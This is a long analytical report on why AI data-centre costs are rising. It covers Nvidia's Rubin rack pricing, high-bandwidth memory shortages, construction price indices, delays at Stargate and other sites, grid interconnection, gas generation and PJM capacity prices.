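Nvidia promises that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack will produce ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200 rack, at a tenth of the cost per token, according to Hsiao (2026), *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*. Token output depends on memory, network and software as well as arithmetic speed, so the gain varies greatly with the task and the baseline. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Rubin with the strongest configuration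 of the GB300, a later Blackwell rack, and estimated that Rubin would bring in 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*.

Even the smaller gain explains why customers accept the higher price. A company with a fixed supply of electricity can sell more computing only by getting more out of each watt. Huang says that a gigawatt earns about $40 billion a year. If so, a 39% advantage would be worth around $11 billion a year in revenue, while Rubin adds less than $7 billion to the purchase price. Huang gave that figure while promoting his products, but even at half that revenue, customers would recover the extra cost in little more than a year, excluding running costs.

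Prices per chip were already rising before this generation. Bernstein puts a Rubin GPU at about $55,000, plus roughly $15,000 for its high-bandwidth memory. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, memory included. The price of a top Nvidia chip has therefore grown about 1.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the 1.2-fold that Pilz and colleagues found for the cost per chip in leading clusters. Most of this increase paid for a different and far more capable product, as with the office machine in the Defense Department's example.

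### Nvidia's margin

Nvidia keeps a large part of what its customers spend. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Bernstein's analysts calculated in 2025 that GPUs accounted for 39% of all spending on a data centre and that Nvidia's gross profit accounted for about 29%, or about $10 billion on a $35 billion site.

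This explains much of why a gigawatt is expensive, but not why the cost is rising. To explain the increase, the margin would have to rise too, but Nvidia expects it to fall to 71–72% as Rubin shipments grow. Chip prices can still rise while the margin falls, because a company that passes on a higher component cost dollar for dollar earns the same profit on a higher price.

Large buyers can instead use custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, whose suppliers typically accept lower margins. Bernstein estimates that racks built around such chips would cut a site's total cost by only about 19%. Buyers still have to pay for memory, packaging, networking and the building.

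### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI has also estimated the cost of AI chip components, which is separate from the price customers pay. Across the four big American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. The totals cover the chip and its board but not racks, networks or buildings.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The processor's share stayed at 13–14%, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. These shares are based on uncertain prices. If only the cost of memory is in doubt, its share at the end of 2025 was between 60% and 67%. If every component's price is off by as much as Epoch AI thinks plausible, and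 the errors all shift memory's share in the same direction, the range widens to 54–73%, which overlaps with the range for early 2024.

Packaging was the first component to run short. Nvidia's leading chips need a technique called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. From late 2024 to early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its capacity, and the shortage eased.

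HBM ran short next. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. American export controls shut Chinese buyers out of the market at the end of 2024, which should have left more for everyone else, but the four designers were moving to chips that needed far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using almost the entire supply. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines inside them.

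Processors have been easier to get, although TSMC's most advanced factories are also busy. AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could outbid the makers of phone and PC chips. Epoch AI expects outbidding them to become harder as Rubin moves to a newer process and AI takes a larger share of the wafers.

Much of the growth in memory's share of costs through the end of 2025 came from putting more memory on each chip. In 2026 the price of memory became a larger factor. Bernstein put the newest type, HBM4, at about $16.60 per gigabyte in mid-2026 and expected about $53 in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin ships in volume. That increase would raise the cost of the memory on one rack's GPUs from about $340,000 to $1.09 million. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers.

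The same rack also contains about $800,000 of ordinary memory for its Vera processors and $1.28 million of storage. In November 2025, Bernstein's analysts called storage a minor item, at 1% to 1.5% of total spending. In their Rubin estimate, it is nearly 10%. Memory and storage together account for about $3.2 million of the rack's $9.1 million cost, compared with roughly $2 million at earlier prices.

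Over 3,557 racks, that $1.2 million difference adds about $4.3 billion per gigawatt. This part of Rubin's higher cost is purely a price increase, because buyers get the same gigabytes for more money. It also explains most of the gap between Bernstein's rack price and Morgan Stanley's widely quoted figure of about $8 million, which Bernstein's analysts attribute to outdated memory prices. Their own estimate depends on a forecast for 2027, so it could be too high or too low. They also think Nvidia may ship racks with less processor memory and let customers add more later, which would lower the advertised price but not the cost of a fully equipped rack.

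### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage extends well beyond AI chips. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer, and the same three companies dominate both. AI servers also need large amounts of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. In December 2025 the market research firm IDC warned that demand from AI data centres was outpacing supply and that the effects could last well into 2027 (*Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, 2025).

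Long-term contracts and AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose by 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND (Mediasat, *IDC*, 2026). In its forecast of 2 December 2026, IDC expects memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold over the year. New memory factories take years to build, so output cannot have grown nearly that much, and most of the extra revenue must come from higher prices.

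Makers of cheap devices can't match what AI companies will pay for memory. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012. The average phone would cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7%, and $682 in 2027. PC shipments would drop to 227 million in 2027, the lowest since 2005.

The average phone price overstates how much the prices of individual phones have risen, because the average also rises when cheap models disappear. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It also expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30%. Some manufacturers have kept the price and reduced the memory instead, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

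Smartphone forecasts have changed within months. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave IDC's forecast in August, and IDC now expects a 14% drop. It has since also cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones and raised the price increase it expects that year from about 7% to 16.5%. Counterpoint, a rival firm, expects shipments to fall by only 6% in 2027.

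IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and some industry sources expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. Some large cloud companies have already secured supplies through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*. IDC expects output from new factories to go first to AI and other servers, which earn memory makers higher margins. The shortage should therefore ease for data-centre builders before it does for phone makers.

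## Construction prices, enlarged plans and delays

The buildings, cooling and power equipment around the chips account for about $12 billion of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power. They are also getting more expensive, but at the sites with the fullest public records, enlarged plans have added far more to the announced cost than higher construction prices have.

### What the construction index measures

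News reports on construction prices mostly rely on an annual index from Turner & Townsend, a British company that manages building projects and their costs. The company collects costs from sites that are recently finished or under construction, then adjusts them to fit one standard design so that it can compare cities. In the 2025 edition, the standard design was an air-cooled data centre with 30 to 50 MW of IT power, built to order for a large cloud company, according to Turner & Townsend's methodology. The index covers the structure, the interior work, the mechanical and electrical equipment, and the contractor's overheads, profit and contingency, but not land, utility works, professional fees or the computers.

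In Turner & Townsend's 2026 edition, the average North American construction price is $12.06 per watt, or about $12 billion per gigawatt, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026). Epoch AI's allowance is almost the same but also includes land and utility works, so Turner & Townsend's figure would be somewhat higher on the same basis.

Turner & Townsend's index of data centre construction costs rose by 15% in 2022, according to the trade magazine BD+C (2022), and by 6% in 2023, according to DigiWorld's *Data centre sector eyes key emerging markets to deliver on soaring demand*. The firm's own page, *Data centre construction cost trends*, shows rises of 9% in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives 6% for 2026. These rises compound to about 49% in five years, or about 8% a year. The total is approximate because the firm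 keeps adding cities, and in 2026 it also enlarged the standard site to 60 MW.

US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026, about three times the average yearly increase of the past decade, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). Al Bayan reports the same increase for Europe and North America combined. These averages cover cities with very different prices. The 2026 figures below come from Exame's *Construir data center em SP sai 22% mais barato* (2026), and most of the 2025 figures from Turner & Townsend.

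| City | 2025, dollars per watt | 2026, dollars per watt | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 10.0 | 12.60 | 26% |
| Osaka | 14.1 | 17.15 | 22% |
| Tokyo | 15.2 | 18.28 | 20% |
| Silicon Valley | 13.3 | 15.01 | 13% |
| Zurich | 14.2 | 15.93 | 12% |
| São Paulo | 10.75 | 11.66 | 8% |
| Northern Virginia | 10.92 | 11.80 | 8% |
| Frankfurt | 11.6 | 12.49 | 8% |
| Singapore | 14.5 | 15.39 | 6% |

Construction prices in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, rose by much less than 13%. Exchange rates also affect the figures outside the United States, because the firm converts all prices into dollars and a weaker dollar makes a building in Dublin look more expensive.

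The property company Cushman & Wakefield found a similar rise with its own data. Its guide to the United States and Canada shows construction costs per megawatt up 21% between the fourth quarter of 2024 and August 2026, according to IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026). That is about 11% a year. Turner & Townsend's figures of 5.5% worldwide for 2025 and 13% in the United States for 2026 compound to a similar 19%, although the two firms count different items.

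Unlike the rising price of AI chips, the 13% rise in construction prices is close to a pure price increase, because the standard building has barely changed. It adds about $1.6 billion per gigawatt to construction costs of $12 billion, which is only 4% of the $38 billion total. By comparison, the higher memory and storage prices in Bernstein's estimate for Rubin add $4.3 billion.

### Spending has grown much faster than prices

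American spending on data-centre construction grew by 90% in the year to September 2026, to an annual rate of $96 billion, according to Census Bureau data in Richter's *No Inflection Point Yet* (2026). If prices rose 13%, the volume of building rose by about 68% (1.90 ÷ 1.13 = 1.68), and price increases would explain about a fifth of the growth in spending. This estimate is rough because, as Richter notes, the Census figures leave out the equipment that supplies the servers with power, which the price index includes.

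News reports sometimes confuse construction prices with construction spending. *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*, a UA.News summary of a CNBC report, describes the 13% as growth in spending. Forecasters also underestimated spending. Jacobs (2026), in *Data centers are now the fastest-growing part of US construction*, reported that the consultancy FMI expected spending on data-centre construction to grow by 23% in 2026.

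The cost of an average project more than doubled within a year, from $438 million to $1 billion, according to the construction data company ConstructConnect, while floor area grew by only 9.2%. The cost per square foot therefore also doubled, which ConstructConnect suggests is due to rising material costs and greater complexity. But neither index shows the cost per watt rising nearly that fast, so most of the increase probably comes from builders fitting far more computing power into each square foot, along with the cooling and electrical equipment it needs. A developer who pays twice as much for a building of the same size may be getting nearly twice the capacity.

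### Cooling, electrical equipment and labour

The index describes an air-cooled building, so it leaves out the extra cost of the liquid cooling that AI racks need. In 2025, Turner & Townsend found that American sites with liquid cooling cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled ones of similar IT capacity. In the 2026 edition, the difference is around 10%, according to EnterpriseAM.

The 2025 edition also breaks down the cost of each type of building by share. The figures below set the cost of an air-cooled site at 100 and assume that a liquid-cooled one costs 8.5% more, the middle of the range.

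| Part | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical work and equipment, mainly cooling | 22 | 36 |
| Electrical work and equipment | 54 | 52 |
| Structure and architecture | 14 | 10 |
| Contractor's overheads and fees | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | about 109 |

Mechanical work costs over 60% more in a liquid-cooled data center than in an air-cooled one, but savings elsewhere cover part of the difference. Dense racks need a smaller building, and some AI sites need less backup power than cloud sites, where an interruption would immediately affect paying customers. The premium raises the cost only once, when a company switches designs, so it can't explain why the same air-cooled building cost 13% more in 2026 than a year earlier.

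Electrical equipment is a better candidate, since it accounts for around half the cost of either type. The price of switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that distribute power around a site, has risen 60%, and some equipment now takes more than two years to arrive, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. But the same article puts power infrastructure at only 21% of Cushman & Wakefield's total. Even if the price of all power infrastructure had risen as fast as that of switchgear since late 2024, it would explain less than half of the 21% increase.

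Builders are also short of skilled workers. In the 2026 survey accompanying Turner & Townsend's index, 81% of more than 400 industry specialists reported moderate or severe limits on skilled labour in their markets, with the greatest need in the mechanical and electrical trades, according to Al Bayan. Only just over a quarter thought their contractors had enough capacity for the work already lined up, according to UA.News. These are opinions from an industry that benefits when clients expect high prices, but regional data support them. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) found that building costs rose by over 7% in Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9% nationally. Construction suppliers and crews work mostly within their own region, so a few very large sites can exhaust the local supply.

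Immigration enforcement and tariffs affect American builders of every kind, so they explain little of the gap between data centres and other buildings. According to Jacobs, a third of construction firms said that immigration enforcement had affected them within six months, and 40% said they had raised their bids in response to actual or proposed tariffs on metals and lumber. BD+C's *U.S. construction outlook softens as tariffs and labor pressures keep costs elevated* reported that Turner & Townsend expected bid prices for American construction in general to rise 4.25% in 2026. About two thirds of the 13% therefore seems specific to data centres.

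Much of that part probably comes from tight deadlines. Paul Barry, who leads Turner & Townsend's North American data-centre work, says contractors are adding financial protection to their prices, according to International Business Times. Contractors on a tight schedule face overtime, extra staff and the risk of missing the deadline. Since the index includes profit and contingency, it rises when contractors charge more for that risk, even if wages and steel prices stay the same.

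Building quickly also creates extra work. *Data Centre Construction In 2026* (2026), an article by Stephenson Harwood, a law firm that advises developers and contractors, describes clients who order equipment before the designs are complete and start building before they have settled key technical decisions. When a decision changes, crews may have to redo work, and contractors can claim for extra time and money. Some owners split a project into many contracts to save money and keep control, which creates more points where one contractor's delay can hold up another.

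Larger sites don't necessarily cost less per watt either. In 2025 Turner & Townsend expected the biggest campuses to bring economies of scale. In the 2026 edition, the firm warns that shortages of labour and equipment, complex designs and tight schedules can cancel those savings, according to Al Bayan. Barry expects prices to rise another 6% to 10% over the next year and says many large projects already include such rises in their contracts, according to UA.News. Most owners with signed contracts should therefore be able to absorb them without going over budget.

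### Larger plans at Abilene and in Mississippi

Abilene's budget rose from $3.4 billion to $15 billion mostly because the plan added six buildings. At the original price per building, those six account for $10.2 billion of the $11.6 billion increase, or 88%. The remaining $1.4 billion comes from a higher price per building. At the index's rates for 2024 and 2025, seven months of inflation would add 3% to 5% to the price of the six later buildings, or $0.3 to $0.5 billion, which is well under half of that $1.4 billion.

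In 2024 Amazon announced that it would invest $10 billion in two data centre complexes in Mississippi. In early 2025 Bloomberg found a figure of $16 billion in state planning documents. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Data Center Project Sees 60% Cost Jump* attributes the higher figure largely to servers, fibre-optic cables and other IT components. Servers, cables and other technology made up $7.2 billion of the total, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s $16 billion data center bet* (2025).

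But Amazon had already said it would spend more than the first figure, so the increase was not an overrun. In 2024 Roger Wehner, the economic development director of its cloud business, told an audience in Mississippi that $10 billion was "our minimum public commitment" and that the company would spend "tens of billions", according to the local broadcaster SuperTalk.

Construction inflation can explain only a small part of the extra $6 billion. If the whole $10 billion had risen in line with the 2024 index, inflation would have added $0.9 billion. The other $5 billion or so must come from a larger plan, more expensive hardware, or costs that the first announcement left out. The figures don't show how much each contributed, because they don't include the capacity or the number of servers at either date.

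In April 2026 Amazon added an $11 billion expansion in the same county. The Mississippi Governor's Office's *Amazon continues Mississippi expansion* (2026) includes it in a $25 billion total for the state, along with the original $10 billion and two smaller projects of $3 billion and $1 billion. Because that total uses the original $10 billion rather than the $16 billion, the state documents may already have shown some of the $11 billion, and adding it to the $16 billion could count that money twice.

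### The dropped expansion and the wider Stargate programme

Abilene is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank are building data centres for OpenAI. Stargate's seven American sites total more than 9 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). This works out to roughly $55 billion per gigawatt, slightly above the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive quotes.

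In September 2025 OpenAI described a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near Abilene, but it later dropped the plan. Microsoft then took the neighbouring site, which will still get a data centre, so the change would count as a cancelled lease but not as an abandoned building. Epoch AI puts the site at 900 MW and the press at about 700 MW, perhaps because one figure counts facility power and the other IT power.

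The $15 billion covers only the eight original buildings, so it excludes the expansion. The expansion still shows why announced gigawatts are a poor guide to a company's spending. CRE Daily reports that the North American pipeline of data-centre projects is worth $2.3 trillion. At the Census Bureau's September rate of $96 billion a year, American builders would need 24 years to complete it, or a little over four years if spending kept growing by 90% a year. Part of the $2.3 trillion may be for items that the Census figures omit. Even so, unless spending keeps growing rapidly for several more years, much of the pipeline will be late or never built.

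### How long the sites take

Building a gigawatt of data center capacity often takes more than two years, though the fastest sites need two years or less. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Most of the Stargate schedules in Epoch AI's report fall in the upper half of that range.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Projected completion | Time |
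|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | 2¼ years |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3¼ years |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3¼ years |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3 years |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3 years |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | 2¾ years |

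These dates are projections of when the last part of each site will be ready, but owners open their sites in stages. The first building at Shackelford County was due by the end of 2026, although that is the developer's date for handing it over to the tenant, who then has to install and test the computers. The first building at Milam County was due by October 2026.

Two Stargate sites appear to be behind the schedule OpenAI gave. In September 2025 OpenAI said that a data centre at Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to operate the next year, and that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. According to Epoch AI, satellite images seven months later showed some cleared land at Lordstown but no large-scale data-centre construction, and local authorities had banned future data centres. Its analysts thought Lordstown would probably reach no more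 than 0.3 GW, and they expected Milam County to be complete only at the end of 2028. If they are right, the 1.5 GW will arrive more than a year and a half late. However, OpenAI said only that the sites could reach 1.5 GW by about March 2027, and the Ohio site is mainly a server factory.

At other sites, construction has stayed closer to forecasts. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to pass 1 GW in January 2026, and its later records show 1.1 GW in March. It expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW in May 2026, the month it became the largest known site. Epoch AI made these forecasts a few months ahead for sites already well under way, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether the owners met their original schedules.

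Even finding out what is running can be difficult. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.6 GW in operation, with four of its eight buildings working. By 23 April it had cut the estimate to 0.3 GW. A study of delays that relies on satellite images can overstate operating capacity in the same way, because a building with a finished roof and working chillers may still be waiting for its servers.

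Electricity causes many of the delays. In the 2026 survey, 56% of respondents called power supply a serious obstacle, and 84% said that connecting a site to the grid takes at least a year, according to Exame. At least three Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid the wait. Epoch AI expects this to save time but raise costs.

### What six months' delay costs

Suppose a company borrows the full $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power at 7% interest, and the site opens six months late:

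$38 billion × 0.07 × 0.5 ≈ $1.3 billion

The extra interest is 3.5% of the purchase price, though it wouldn't normally count as an overrun.

The calculation assumes that the company has already spent the whole loan. Owners usually have some control over how much they have spent, because servers arrive last. If only the $12 billion for the building and its power supply is outstanding, six months' interest is $0.4 billion. A delay therefore costs the most when the chips arrive before the hall is finished.

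Chips in a warehouse also lose value. At the rate Cottier and colleagues used, about 28% a year, $26 billion of servers and network equipment loses about $3.9 billion in six months, three times the interest. The loss may be smaller now, since the shortage of computing has kept rents for older chips high. An owner who sells computing also has to wait six months for revenue.

These sums help to explain why contractors can charge so much. To avoid $1.3 billion of interest, an owner could justify paying 11% more for the $12 billion of construction, nearly as much as American construction prices rose in 2026. Including the loss of value, the owner could justify paying over 40% more. For an owner who has already bought the chips, paying for overtime is usually cheaper than opening late.

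If construction is delayed, an owner who hasn't yet ordered chips can buy more efficient ones. Epoch AI expects Abilene, due for completion in the third quarter of 2026, to provide about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and the sites due at the end of 2028 to provide about 2.1 million, assuming that chips keep becoming more efficient at the usual rate. That is 2.5 times as much computing per gigawatt in two and a quarter years, or growth of about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a six-month delay would give the owner roughly 22% more computing per gigawatt.

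The gain from a delay comes in jumps, when a new generation of chips comes out. An owner whose delay moves the purchase from Blackwell to Rubin would get about twice the computing per gigawatt at a higher price, but a delay within the same generation would bring very little gain. The hall may also need changes, because Rubin racks draw far more power, and cooling and cabling designed for Blackwell won't necessarily be enough.

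## Electricity supply and who pays for it

Difficulty getting electricity delays many AI sites, although electricity is one of the smaller items in their budgets. A developer who wants a gigawatt needs power stations with spare capacity and lines that can carry the power, and many parts of the United States are short of both. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, more than double their current share, according to Quartz (2026).

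### From request to connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts. As RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* explains, the two then send a request to the company that owns the high-voltage lines, which coordinates with the regional grid operator if there is one. In the first study, engineers add the new customer to a computer model of the grid and look for lines and transformers that would overload. A second study lists the upgrades needed, with rough prices. In New York, National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* allows for a final cost up to 30% above the estimate or 15% below it.

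These studies take 6 to 24 months in regions with an organised power market and 3 to 12 months at some utilities elsewhere, according to a presentation by Thomas to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid specialists. The queue adds to the delay because each project changes how much capacity is left for the next. Many of the projects are not serious, since developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, as Goldman reports in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a property economist quoted there, expects companies to build only 180 of the 565 GW they are planning.

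Once the developer signs a contract and posts a deposit, the utility builds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the average wait is 128 weeks, according to Quartz. Since 2020, prices for transformers and power regulators have risen faster than those in all but one of the 47 categories in the US producer price index, according to Goldman. If the existing power lines are full, the utility also has to build new ones, which takes far longer than building the data centre.

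Companies that generate their own power have to wait for gas turbines. A large turbine takes about five years to arrive and a small one 18 to 36 months, according to Utility Dive, while Quartz reports waits of up to seven years.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1½ to 3 years |
| Grid studies | 3 to 24 months |
| Large power transformer | 2½ years |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | 2¾ years |
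| Small gas turbine | 1½ to 3 years |
| Large gas turbine | 5 to 7 years |
| New transmission line | 5 to 10 years |

Some of these steps can overlap, but no amount of overtime on the building site makes a transmission line arrive sooner.

PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, is trying to shorten the studies. In November 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power, to approve a single 12-month study of new large customers and new power plants together. PJM expects this to be twice as fast as the current process, but the first round would not open until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM also proposes to connect sites sooner if they can cut their use within five minutes when told to. A site's first failure to do so would suspend the service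 for 120 days, and a second would end it, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

### The yearly bill

Epoch AI assumes that a site with 1 GW of IT power uses 14% more electricity than its computers do, that the computers draw 71% of their maximum on average, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. That price is the 2024 industrial average, weighted towards the states where developers build data centres. The yearly bill is then:

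1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

This is about 7% of the site's total yearly cost of $8.5 billion.

Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, put the annual electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site at $1.3 billion. His gigawatt is facility power, which includes cooling. At Epoch AI's electricity price, running such a site at full power all year would cost only $0.73 billion, so Liu must have assumed a much higher price. His figure works out to about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site always runs at full power, or about 21 cents at 71% use.

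The price of electricity therefore matters little to the owner of a new site. Doubling Epoch AI's electricity price would raise the site's yearly cost from $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion. A finished site without power still costs its owner nearly all of the other $7.9 billion a year, or about $0.66 billion a month, which is more than a year of electricity. If the owner has put up the building but not yet bought the chips, an idle month costs only about $0.13 billion, and the delay has to last four or five months to cost as much as a year's electricity. Neither monthly figure includes lost sales. Power Magazine makes a similar point about utilities, that a wait of several years can have the same effect as a refusal.

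The price of electricity matters more as a site ages. An owner who has already paid for the chips will run them for as long as they earn more than their running costs, so expensive power shortens their useful life.

### Generating power on site

Companies that won't wait for a grid connection usually choose gas, but gas plants are getting much more expensive. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, turbines will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times their 2019 price. Manufacturers had orders for 110 GW at the end of 2025 and can make 60 to 70 GW a year. They are expanding, but only a few suppliers can cast the blades for the hottest part of the turbine.

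A complete combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity, costs about $2,157 per kilowatt, according to BloombergNEF figures in Hoodline's *Sticker Shock As U.S. Gas Plant Costs Soar 66 Percent* (2026). That is 66%, or about $860 per kilowatt, more than two years earlier. Turbines can account for less than half of the increase, since their price will have risen by only about $400 per kilowatt over eight years. Most of the rest must come from labour, other equipment and contractors' margins.

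Other estimates vary with the completion date. Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon* gives $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt for plants opening soon and $2,000 or more for those due in 2030 or 2031. The consultancy E3 found too much variation to identify a "typical" plant. It expects costs to moderate in the long run but doesn't specify when (*RECOST Q1 2026*, 2026).

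At $2,157 per kilowatt, a plant big enough for a site with 1 GW of IT power would cost about $2.5 billion before any spare turbines, adding 6% or 7% to the $38 billion purchase price. The electricity need not cost much more than grid power. Gas Outlook's *Gas plant costs rise* (2026) puts the lifetime cost of electricity from new combined-cycle plants at $51 to $129 per megawatt-hour, averaging $90. For the site in Epoch AI's model, that is $0.36 billion to $0.91 billion a year, compared with $0.59 billion from the grid. New solar and wind farms are cheaper on average, but they can't run a data centre around the clock without storage or backup.

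Developers that need power quickly can't get it at the combined-cycle price. xAI brought mobile gas turbines to the first Colossus in Memphis because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time. These turbines arrive sooner but burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour. They can still be worth the expense, because power at twice the grid price costs an extra $0.59 billion a year, less than leaving the site idle for one month. According to Quartz, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, also in Memphis, to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, which is too soon to wait for a newly ordered large turbine.

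Elsewhere, the plants are as large as a utility's. At Portsmouth, Ohio, SB Energy plans 9.2 GW of gas generation for $33 billion, or about $3,600 per kilowatt. This is far above BloombergNEF's figure, perhaps because the $33 billion covers more than the power plant. According to Wood Mackenzie, the project could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines, at a time when GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, was making about 50 a year.

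Utility Dive reports that the utility Entergy plans to build seven combined-cycle plants, totalling 5.2 GW, for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. At BloombergNEF's price these would cost about $11 billion, though Entergy reserved equipment early and may pay less. A power plant can run for decades, much longer than the chips it supplies, so somebody has to pay for it if the data centre closes or never reaches its planned size.

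### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM pays power stations to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. It sets the price by auction, in dollars per megawatt per day. The prices below come from Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*. PJM's simulations of an auction without a price cap come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

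| Year of delivery | Auction price | Price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap in force |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap in force |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

The total cost of PJM's capacity auctions rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion a year. Even so, the latest auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability target (PJM, 2026). Some customers don't pay the auction price because they have their own plants or contracts.

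For a site with 1 GW of IT power, the increase in capacity prices since 2024/25 adds roughly $120 million a year, or 1.4% of the site's total yearly cost. Households notice the increase far more in their bills. New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month in 2025, according to Energy News Beat.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

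The auction pays one price to every power station it selects, old or new. Extra demand from data centres can therefore raise the cost of all 138,000 MW that PJM buys, including what households need. In an analysis cited by Quartz, the Pew Research Center attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025/26 increase to data centres and expected bills to rise by $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio.

Data centres weren't the only cause. E3 also lists supply-side factors, including a change in how much capacity PJM credits to fossil-fuel plants, which reduced the supply on offer. But data centres' role has grown. PJM's 2025 forecast had peak demand rising by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA.

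*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the think tank ITIF, blames market rules for the jump in electricity prices. In some regions, generators receive payments based on forecast demand, so households can pay to supply data centres that don't exist yet. It argues that similar growth in demand has not caused the same jump in prices where generators earn money only for the power they deliver. This explains why bills rose so unevenly, but the rules in PJM, one such region with forecast-based payments, don't raise prices by themselves. Prices there were low until expected demand caught up with supply.

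The forecasts are doubtful, though. PJM planned an extra "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW to cover its shortfall. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

Large customers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each to cover that spending. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If the utility has enough spare capacity, it can spread the same $1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If it has to spend another $300 million a year, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. If it spends that money and the data centre never opens, the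 other customers pay 13 cents.

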